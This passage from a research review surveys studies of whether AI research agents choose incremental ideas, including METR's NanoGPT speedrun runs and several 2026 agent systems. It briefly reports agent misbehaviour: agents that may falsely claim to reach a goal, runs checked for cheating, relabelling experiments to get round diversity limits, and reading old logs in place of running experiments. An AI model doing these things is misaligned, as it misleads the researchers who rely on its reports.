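| Equal | 18 | 16 |
| Novelty counts double | 21 | 24 |

The bold idea wins only if novelty counts at least 1.4 times as much as each of the other two. A developer who copied the scientists' weights would also reproduce their preference for safer ideas.

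The scores may make agents more cautious. The scientists rated ideas similar to their own as more probable and feasible but less novel. A judge trained to predict their probability ratings may therefore learn to rate familiar ideas as more likely to be true. Those ratings may be accurate, since an author has usually tested the familiar idea. But filtering by this score will keep an agent near published work, while filtering by the novelty score will move it away.

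*Sparks of Science* (2025) reports a similar shift in models trained to write hypotheses rather than judge them. After fine-tuning on hypotheses from published papers, two small Llama models beat their untuned versions on feasibility in 74% to 86% of comparisons but lost to them on novelty in 54% to 86%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged these comparisons and may have the weaknesses that Evans and his colleagues found in other models, though a second judge, o3-mini, mostly agreed with it.

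No one has yet reported what happens when an agent uses the judge trained on scientists' ratings to choose its projects. The judge may help an agent choose the better of two answers. But its training data has no examples of scientists comparing two different puzzles, so it has not been directly trained to judge which puzzle is more worth working on.

### A robot loop with one researcher's taste

*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* describes a system with a different source of judgement, a program that encodes one researcher's preferences. The system's task is to train a simulated four-legged robot to cross a room full of cylindrical obstacles. The robot learns at one density of obstacles and is tested at six, with crowded rooms counting most. The researchers built the system after an earlier loop like Karpathy's had drifted into small refinements.

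For each experiment, the new system requires the agent to fill in a card before training starts. The agent writes down what it expects and which result would refute that expectation, and it can't change either afterwards. The preferences are stored in a component called kkanbu, a network of the researcher's stances, values and ways of reasoning. The agents consult it when they search the literature, design the next experiment, decide what to analyse, and choose which open question to take up next.

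The researchers ran the system twice across the same 11 lines of research, once with kkanbu and once without.

| | With kkanbu | Without kkanbu |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 45 | 34 |
| Hypotheses refuted, of 27 completed experiments | 20 | 19 |
| Best score after training | 88.48 | 90.96 |
| Best score with a filter added after training | 92.43 | – |
| Experiments on test-time adaptation | 5 | 0 |

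Test-time adaptation means changing how the robot behaves during use, without more training. In the most successful example, a filter checks whether the robot's next movement would make it hit an obstacle. The filter raised the score of an already trained robot from 87.54 to 92.43, the highest in either run. This result is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best of five settings using the same test.

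The version without kkanbu did not drift either. After two failed experiments, it found that the expert program its robot imitated never stepped sideways in about 8.65 million frames of demonstrations. It made new demonstrations that included sidestepping, which led to its best score, 90.96. The cards and the crowded-room score therefore seem to have been enough to prevent drift, though the comparison did not include a loop without them.

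The difference in direction is less certain than it looks. If the five experiments on test-time adaptation had fallen at random among all 79, all five would have landed in the kkanbu run about 5% of the time. Experiments in the same line of research also influence each other, so the real probability is higher. The decision records are better evidence, since they show that kkanbu itself wrote the design of the filter. But a different researcher operated each run, and their choices may have contributed to the difference.

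The researcher's profile also lists test-time adaptation as one of four directions worth exploring, so it is unclear whether the agents needed a network of preferences or only a list of those four directions. A third run with the list in its instructions could have shown which.

Kkanbu also passed lessons between lines of research. Without it, seven lines separately identified the problem with the expert program before one acted on it. However, Kkanbu's own hypotheses were right no more often, and its numerical predictions were usually wrong. The researchers, who ran the evaluation themselves, conclude that Kkanbu changed where the loop searched but did not raise the score. People had already chosen the robot, the room and the test, so Kkanbu changed the direction only within a fixed problem.

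### When people set the goal

A person can also push an agent further without telling it which method to use. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026) describes this approach in electronic design automation, the software that engineers use to design chips. The researchers set a demanding goal and rejected results that fell short. They told some agents that the goal was achievable, to stop them from surveying why the task was difficult instead of attempting it. They told others that the approaches explored so far could not reach the goal.

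These instructions address a problem seen in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, where agents dropped their most ambitious targets within ten hours. But an agent that has to believe a goal is achievable may claim to have reached it when it hasn't. The researchers who gave the instructions used them to guide the search and did not let agents use them as assumptions in a proof. Their work is a case study, so it can't show what the same agents would have produced without the pressure.

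*Atria Dawn* (2026) analyses 769 task records from 56 participants in a project that developed a language model with the help of agents. For decisions about methods and parameters, most often an agent proposed the option and a person selected it (55.4%). Agents made only 16.9% of the proposals for decisions about goals or scope, and people made the final choice in 93.4% of those decisions.

The developers say that most of the agents' proposals were variations within a direction a researcher had already set. This could be because the agents lacked ideas or because nobody had asked them for goals. The figures come from the participants' own accounts and don't distinguish between these explanations.

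To make the proposals less uniform, the developers recommend setting up communication channels between agents. They did not report testing this advice, and other evidence suggests it could backfire. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that dense communication made groups of agents converge too early on open-ended tasks, and that adding more agents brought diminishing returns. It recommends preserving independence and disagreement. Agents could perhaps develop ideas separately first and exchange them later.

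The Atria Dawn developers also observed that the same agent explored far more broadly when researchers guided it with their own questions, preferences and trade-offs. They give no measurement of this, but kkanbu was built to do something similar.

### Standard techniques that agents consider creative

Other remedies try to make the agent explore more. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) first studied why agents stop exploring. They gave four agents 20 published scientific benchmarks, on topics such as forecasting the carbon stored in forests and finding features on Mars. Each agent started from the best published model and had 12 hours and eight powerful graphics processors to improve its score. The agents could not see the test data. A separate agent ran the final test, and another checked each run for cheating.

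At least one agent beat the published result on every benchmark, but mostly with standard techniques such as adjusting the learning rate or making the model larger. Zhong and colleagues found three recurring problems:

- **The agents overrated their ideas.** Claude Code repeatedly described cosine learning-rate schedules as a creative breakthrough. These schedules lower the size of the training steps along a cosine curve, and have been standard for years.
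- **They stopped exploring.** An agent often had varied ideas early on. After finding in the first hour that a certain component helped, it might spend the rest of the run trying different learning rates and random starting points.
- **They left processors idle.** Some ran experiments one after another that could have run at the same time.

Zhong and colleagues then wrote three sets of instructions, which they call skills. The first tells the agent to read widely and plan as a "crazy research scientist" who despises parameter tuning. The second covers how to run experiments efficiently and tells the agent to prioritize ambitious ones. The third interrupts the agent every hour with questions, such as whether an expert in the field would be interested in what the agent is trying.

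| | Mean gain over the published result | Median gain | Benchmarks with a larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.4% | 5.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with skills | 20.1% | 8.5% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.4% | 3.8% | – |
| Codex with skills | 8.1% | 5.5% | 12 of 20 |

Mean gains nearly double, but median gains, calculated from the results for each benchmark, rise by only about 50%. A few benchmarks with very large gains account for much of the difference.

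One of them involved a larger change. The task was to predict how electricity flows through a power grid. Without the skills, Opus adjusted the training goal and the learning rate, and reduced the error by 64.4%. With them, it noticed that it could calculate the error from the laws of physics, without any correct answers to learn from. It made this error the main training goal, then used the model's prediction as a starting point for solving the physical equations, which reduced the error by 91.0%. This drew on knowledge of the field, but the agent was still pursuing the score it had been given, and Zhong and colleagues consider the gains on most benchmarks marginal and the result of engineering.

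The three skills were tested together, so better use of the processors may explain part of the gain. Zhong and colleagues also wrote the skills after studying the agents' failures on the same 20 benchmarks they used for testing, so gains on new benchmarks could be smaller. They ran the evaluation themselves, in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, whose model gained the most. The hidden test data and the agreement of checking agents from other companies make that less worrying.

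### Lists of obstacles and ideas from other fields

Three other systems from 2026 organise the search around problems instead of code. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) keeps a list of what is holding back its score. *ScientistTwo* works from the limitations of the best published method. *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to look for solutions to similar difficulties in other fields. In all three, people supply the problem.

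| System | What people supply | Main reported result | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro² Agent | A machine-learning competition and its score | Medals in 70.7% of competitions in 24 hours and 76.0% in 48 hours | The developers, using a public benchmark |
| ScientistTwo | A problem from a published paper | Better results than 86 of 107 papers, with an average gain of 25.2% | The developers, with automated reviewers for the papers |
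| IdeaScientist | A problem and a difficulty that current solutions don't overcome | An overall score 14.0% higher than the best open-source system | A language model, Qwen3.6-27B |

Pro² Agent gives each possible solution a belief *b* between 0 and 1, and raises or lowers it after each experiment. It chooses what to try next by

priority = *b* / (*N* + 1)

where *N* is the number of times it has already worked on that obstacle. Suppose the agent believes at 0.8 in a remedy for overfitting (learning the training examples too closely), but has worked on overfitting twice. The priority is 0.8 / 3, or 0.27. A remedy for unbalanced data with a belief of 0.4 has a priority of 0.4 if the agent hasn't yet tried anything for that obstacle, so it goes first.

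This rule discourages the endless tuning that Zhong and colleagues saw. But the list includes only obstacles that limit the score, so the agent can't conclude that the score measures the wrong thing. The agent also changes one thing at a time and undoes any change whose gain falls short of a target. Chen and colleagues therefore retain the keep-if-better rule and improve how the agent chooses which changes to try.

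ScientistTwo gives new ideas more time. It ranks them by novelty and tests the highest-ranked ones on part of the data. If an idea shows promise but does not yet beat the existing method, the agent gets several rounds to adjust the settings before dropping it. This would help with the earlier example of a structural change that needed 11 runs to show a benefit, unless the first results were so poor that the system discarded the idea at once. Later rounds combine improved versions of earlier ideas with untried ones from the original list, so that the search doesn't stay too close to its first successes.

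The developers report that the Stanford Agentic Reviewer scored ScientistTwo's papers above the average accepted paper at two leading conferences. The same reviewer gave the FARS papers much higher scores than people did, so its scores are weak evidence of importance. The 25.2% gain doesn't depend on a reviewer, but it measures improvement on problems that human authors had already chosen and reviewers had accepted.

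IdeaScientist generates ideas but runs no experiments. One agent finds the weakness that existing solutions share, another looks for a mechanism that solved a similar difficulty elsewhere, and a third writes the proposal. For example, web search engines save time by fetching a rough set of candidates before ranking them carefully, and the same method speeds up recommendation systems.

The system draws on a collection of 2.77 million ideas extracted from papers. These serve mainly as literature for the agents to search, and the training used 14,500 recent machine-learning papers. Each agent's training reward is

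reward = 0.85 × (quality + agreement with the human paper + overlap in citations) / 3 + 0.15 × following the rules

as long as the output passes some basic checks. Suppose an excellent but unusual proposal gets 0.9 for quality, 0.1 for agreement and 0.2 for citations, and a decent proposal close to the human paper gets 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6. If both follow the rules, the unusual one earns 0.49 and the conventional one 0.72. Two thirds of the main part of the reward comes from resembling what people did.

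Liu and colleagues also restricted the training papers to those that contribute a method, excluding new datasets, surveys and purely empirical reports. This is reasonable for a system that proposes solutions, but it gives the agents no practice in finding new questions.

They report that the improvement came mostly from novelty, so the reward did not make the proposals more conventional overall. The search for mechanisms in other fields may have outweighed any pull toward convention from the reward. But the judge was Qwen3.6-27B, the model they trained IdeaScientist from, and a model may prefer proposals written in its own style. They did check their measures against other judges and by hand.

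### Searching for variety

A search can also reward variety directly. Quality-diversity search methods keep good candidates of many kinds, whereas a keep-if-better loop keeps only the best. *Praxist* (2026) applies this to research plans. It sorts proposed experiments by the mechanism they rely on, the part of the system they change and their purpose, and limits how many can be of one kind.

If an agent has room for eight experiments and its eight highest-rated proposals all adjust the learning rate, a limit of two per mechanism leaves six places for other mechanisms. In *Praxist*, a program enforces the limits only in the first round, and in later rounds the planning agent treats them as targets. An agent could also get around the limits by describing two adjustments of the learning rate as different mechanisms.

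Limits of this kind make an agent try other approaches, but they don't ensure that those approaches are good. If a model's best proposal with an unfamiliar mechanism is poor, the search uses computing time to find that out. That may still be worthwhile, because an agent that never tries such proposals can't learn which ones work. The categories describe mechanisms, parts and purposes, not research questions, so eight different kinds of experiment can still address the same question.

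## Whether agents are more incremental than human researchers

Most human papers are also small steps. Tang and Yang's agents kept a question from their seed papers about nine times in ten, but they are more cautious than people only if people ask new questions more often. Testing this requires measuring how often researchers take the risky option, then comparing people and agents with the same starting point.

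### How often scientists leave known ground

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, measured how incremental human research is in biomedical chemistry. They used about 6.5 million abstracts to build a network of chemicals, linking any two that appear in the same article. They then sorted the links in each year's articles by whether they had already appeared in earlier articles.

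| Type of link | Share of links, 1983–2008 | Mean citations of projects of this type | Success rate needed to match a repeat project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat: an earlier article linked the two chemicals | 85.8% | 8.38 | – |
| New: both chemicals were known, but nobody had linked them | 12.4% | 11.00 | 76% as high |
| Jump: at least one chemical was new to the network | 1.8% | 12.90 | 65% as high |

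The last column comes from dividing the citation counts. A new project that succeeds 76% as often as a repeat gets the same number of citations on average, because 0.76 × 11.00 is about 8.38. Foster and colleagues doubt that risky projects succeed that often, so a scientist who only wants citations should stay with known links. Some scientists still take the risk, and winners of 137 scientific prizes did so more often than others. Foster and colleagues think the hope of exceptional recognition explains this. An agent has no such incentive unless its developer rewards rare, large successes.

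The mix of strategies hardly changed in 25 years, while the number of possible new links grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known ones.

The 14.2% figure is the share of links that were new or jumps, not the share of papers that were adventurous. An article that mentions five chemicals contains ten pairs, so a paper with one new link may have nine repeats. The figure also covers only published work. If projects with new links succeed half as often as others, they would make up about 25% of attempts. Neither figure is comparable to the 10.5% of agents' ideas that had a new question. A link between two chemicals is much smaller than a research question, but it had to be new to the whole database, while an agent's question only had to be absent from five papers.

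The NanoGPT speedrun, a public machine learning competition, gives some evidence of how human researchers advance. Since May 2024, contributors have tried to train a small language model to a fixed score as fast as possible on fixed hardware, and their 82 records have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, analysed these records and found that the early ones mostly applied known techniques, while the later ones were more often original. From about the 19th record on, the time fell by 57%, but no single contribution cut it by more than 8%, and the average cut was roughly 1.3% per record. People who compete for a fixed score therefore also advance by small steps, though we can't tell from the competition which questions they would choose for themselves.

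### Forty-nine researchers against one agent

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) is the best-known direct comparison, but it is dated because its agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Gupta and Pruthi later searched this agent's proposals for copied methods. In the comparison, 49 researchers had ten days to write one idea each, on one of seven topics such as coding or factual accuracy. The agent wrote ideas on the same topics, using the same template. A language model then rewrote every idea in a uniform style, and in a small test experts did no better than guessing at telling human ideas from machine ideas.

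Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the ideas without knowing who had written them. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the agent's ideas 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The human ideas scored slightly higher for feasibility (6.61 against 6.34), but that difference could be due to chance.

The agent had an advantage because it generated 4,000 ideas per topic and submitted the ones that an automated ranking put on top, while 37 of the 49 researchers thought of their idea only after joining the study. On average, the researchers spent 5.5 hours on their idea and placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas, so it was close to their ordinary work. But the number of ideas the agent generated probably explains little. The ranking predicted the reviewers' scores barely better than guessing, and when one of the researchers picked the agent's best ideas by hand, their novelty rose only to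 5.81.

For the question of easy problems, the greater limitation is that Si and colleagues deliberately fixed the topics. They did so because a model might prefer safer topics, and they wanted to compare ideas rather than taste in topics. They also restricted all ideas to prompting methods, which take few resources to test. The study is evidence that the agent's ideas were not more incremental within a given topic, but it did not test which topics an agent would choose.

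### The same ideas after a hundred hours of work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then tested whether the ideas led to good research. They randomly assigned 43 researchers an idea from the earlier study, 19 written by people and 24 by the agent. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the core method. Another 58 researchers reviewed the papers blind.

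| Score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Agent's ideas, before | Agent's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The agent's ideas dropped significantly more than the human ideas on all four scores, which eliminated the agent's advantage. The human ideas then scored higher on all four, but these differences could be due to chance when each idea counts once.

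It is odd that the novelty scores fell, because the methods and their relation to earlier work had not changed. The second group of reviewers saw a full paper and its code, which probably made it easier to recognise what the method did. If so, about a point of the agent's original novelty score came from how the proposal sounded. This fits Gupta and Pruthi's finding that some of the agent's proposals contained unrecognised copies. But the agent's and people's final novelty scores are nearly equal, so neither study shows that the agent's individual ideas were less novel.

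*ResearchGym* (2026) tested an agent built on a newer model, GPT-5, using five papers that leading conferences had singled out for presentation. The agent received each paper's datasets and baselines but not its method, and had to propose and test its own. It beat the baselines in 1 of 15 attempts and finished about a quarter of the sub-tasks. The comparison favored the human papers, because *ResearchGym* selected them after they had succeeded. The agent's failures included impatience and overconfidence in weak hypotheses, which concern how it pursued an idea as much as which idea it chose.

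Agents and people may also start from similar ideas and diverge later, when people abandon or rework theirs. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own, which is consistent with this.

### Novel one at a time, similar as a group

Reviewers in Si and colleagues' study rated the agent's ideas as more novel than people's, whereas Tang and Yang found that agents' ideas were more similar to each other than human papers were. Both findings can be right, because a reviewer judges one idea against what they know, while exploration breadth measures how much a set of ideas differ from each other.

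Suppose 100 runs of an agent all propose the same fresh idea, while 100 people each propose a different dull one. Reviewers who each see one proposal would rate the agent's proposals higher, even though its 100 runs produced only one idea.

The agent in Si and colleagues' first study came fairly close to this. Si and colleagues listed the titles of its earlier ideas in its prompt and told it not to repeat them. They then removed as duplicates any ideas whose cosine similarity to an earlier one was above 0.8, which left only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas per topic. The agent's ideas therefore got higher novelty ratings but were also very repetitive. People weren't asked for 4,000 ideas on one topic, though, and would surely repeat themselves too if they were.

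Average distance is also a poor way to detect repetition. Tang and Yang measured a breadth of 0.554 for AI ideas and 0.599 for human papers, a gap of 7.5%. A set of 1,300 ideas made up of 13 distinct ones, each copied 100 times, would have a breadth of 0.553 if the 13 were as far apart as human papers, because only about 8% of all pairs would be copies of each other. The agents' real ideas were certainly more varied than that, since they started from thousands of different sets of papers. But the gap in the number of distinct ideas could still be much larger than 7.5%, and counting those ideas directly would be more informative.

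### Three unequal comparisons

Studies often compare published human papers with an agent's unfiltered output. Researchers hold back work they doubt, and what they publish has usually passed peer review, while Tang and Yang kept nearly everything their agents wrote. This difference in filtering can bias the comparison in either direction. Leading venues reject work that reviewers find unoriginal, which makes people look more adventurous than they are, but survivorship bias makes them look more cautious. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

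Human researchers may also revise an idea many times over months of experiments before publishing it, whereas an agent may write one in a few minutes. Two prolific NanoGPT contributors told METR that they spent about 24 hours on each of six records they described, and that most of their time went into ideas that failed. Comparing their finished ideas with an agent's first drafts therefore measures the effect of revision as well as differences in taste.

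The third problem affects breadth in particular. A thousand human papers come from many research groups with different training, equipment and interests, while a thousand AI ideas may come from one model. One researcher's ideas over a career would also cluster. Whether that clustering matters depends on what one wants to know:

- To learn whether a model is narrower than a scientist, compare many ideas from the model with many ideas from one person.
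- To learn whether science would narrow if agents did more of it, compare ideas from all the models in use with ideas from a whole community of researchers.

Adding models does not much improve the agents' result in the second comparison, because in the experiment with 12 models on materials papers, ten models produced only slightly more distinct hypotheses than one.

### A fairer test

A better experiment could combine the controls in Si and colleagues' two studies with an open choice of question.

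1. Give researchers and agents the same broad field, such as machine learning for medicine, with no list of topics and no seed papers.
2. Give each side the same budget in money. At $150 an hour, ten hours of a researcher's time would equal $1,500 of model calls and experiments.
3. Have both sides record every idea they seriously consider, and mark the one they would pursue.
4. Rewrite all proposals in one style and mix them. Ask blind raters whether the question is new, whether the method is new, and how valuable success would be. Tell them to search for earlier sources, whoever wrote the proposal.
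5. Count the distinct ideas in equally large samples from each side.
6. Carry out a random selection from both sides.

The record in the third step separates the questions an agent can think of from the ones it chooses. If its list has as many bold questions as the researchers' lists but it picks the safe ones, the problem is how it selects questions. The last step guards against proposals that only sound novel.

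The test would need a larger sample than the 2024 study, which had 49 ideas per side. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 10% and a 20% rate of new questions takes about 200 proposals per side. The proposals must be independent, so 200 runs of one model would not be enough.

The organisers would also have to isolate the agents' runs from one another. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) had agents explore worlds with made-up laws of nature. When old logs were visible, agents sometimes tried to read them instead of running new experiments, so Rowstron and Chadha had to isolate each run. The human researchers would need a similar rule, because if they could use language models to find ideas, the experiment would compare agents with people who are partly repeating the models' suggestions.

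### Low apples

Economic models offer another way to compare people and agents, by the value of what they find for a given amount of money. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. A person can reach every apple, but an agent can reach only the lowest ones, a share *λ* of the total. If *x*_H and *x*_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and *r*_H and *r*_A are the rates at which they find apples, then

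apples remaining = *λ* × exp(−*r*_H *x*_H − *r*_A *x*_A) + (1 − *λ*) × exp(−*r*_H *x*_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both agents and people can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick. Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples and finds them at a rate of 1 per $1,000, compared with 0.1 for a person.

| Budget | Picked by an agent alone | Picked by a person alone |
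|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $5,000 | 30% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

The agent is better value than a person for budgets up to about $3,400. A second $5,000 run of the agent adds only 0.2 percentage points, because the first run found nearly all the improvements within the agent's reach. Spending that second $5,000 on a person would add about 28 points. An agent can still set a new record by finding easy improvements that people missed.

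Cunningham and Shetty estimate that, as of March 2026, agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about one week of professional work. Elsewhere in the same post they estimate about a month, based on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence, so the figure is rough. They find that agents' contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun are shallow compared with the best human ones. Two of the agents' patches, which used faster library calls and merged two operations on the graphics processor, saved about 1% each. Muon, a training method a person devised for the speedrun, saved 21%.

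In a July 2026 experiment, METR started six models from the 78th record and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days. When METR re-ran their final programs, Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were only random variation. METR estimated from interviews that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% gain. At that rate, $10,000 of human work would make training about 4% faster.

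METR defines an agent's *expenditure horizon* as the budget above which people achieve more than the agent for the same money. It was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, or about 22 and 15 hours of human work. This is less than the week estimated in March, but it isn't evidence that agents got worse, because the 78th record already included some improvements by AI, which left fewer easy ones to find. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, while METR left computing costs out of the human estimate because contributors spent little on them. The result also depends heavily on how much human progress is assumed to cost. If people need only $1,000 for each 1% improvement, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400.

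The kinds of changes agents made are more informative than the horizon. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its program, most of them combinations of a few settings. The competition's maintainer would accept roughly 70% of the two newest models' ideas, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs" that would help less with other models. Human contributors more often changed the architecture or the system around it. One exception among the agents' changes was a faster way to load data, which GPT-5.5 found by measuring how long each part of a training step took. The two agents' largest single changes gained under 1%, compared with an average of 1.3% for human records. But the human list contains only successes, while METR could see everything the agents tried.

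The apple-picking model defines a low apple as one the agent can pick, so an agent that can't reach the high apples looks the same as one that could but doesn't try. To separate these cases, researchers could describe a deep but unpublished human idea to the agent in a sentence or two. If the agent can then make the idea work, its limit is in finding or choosing such ideas.

### When scientists use AI tools

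Data on human scientists who use AI are also relevant, though a person still chooses the problem. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A language model trained to recognise AI methods found them in 310,957 papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations.

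As a group, however, the papers that used AI covered less ground. Hao and colleagues measured the "diameter" of the region that a sample of papers occupied in an embedding space. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers, and it shrank in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Follow-on engagement between scientists was also 22% lower. The best explanation they found was the availability of data, as AI work concentrated in areas that had plenty of it. A topic's popularity and funding were almost unrelated to where scientists adopted AI.

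*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers that used AI scored higher on two measures of novelty and on citations, though the benefit depended on how researchers adopted AI. These findings need not contradict Hao and colleagues', since individual papers can be more novel while the papers as a whole cover a narrower range, as with the ideas of Si and colleagues' agent. In both this study and Hao and colleagues', scientists who chose to use AI may have differed from the others to begin with.

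The tools in Hao and colleagues' data were mostly older methods, such as programs that classify images, and their study excludes computer science, where most research agents work. Their 4.63% figure therefore doesn't estimate how science would change if agents chose the problems. The cause they propose, that scientists whose tools need large datasets look for questions that have them, could still apply to agents. Fujimura's agent, which required public ground truth, kept returning to the same satellite data.

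Individual scientists and laboratories that run agents have different incentives, however. A scientist who joins a crowded, data-rich area gains citations, while everyone shares the loss when other areas are neglected. A laboratory that runs a thousand agents pays for all their duplicated work, so unlike an individual scientist, it has a reason to spread the work over more topics.
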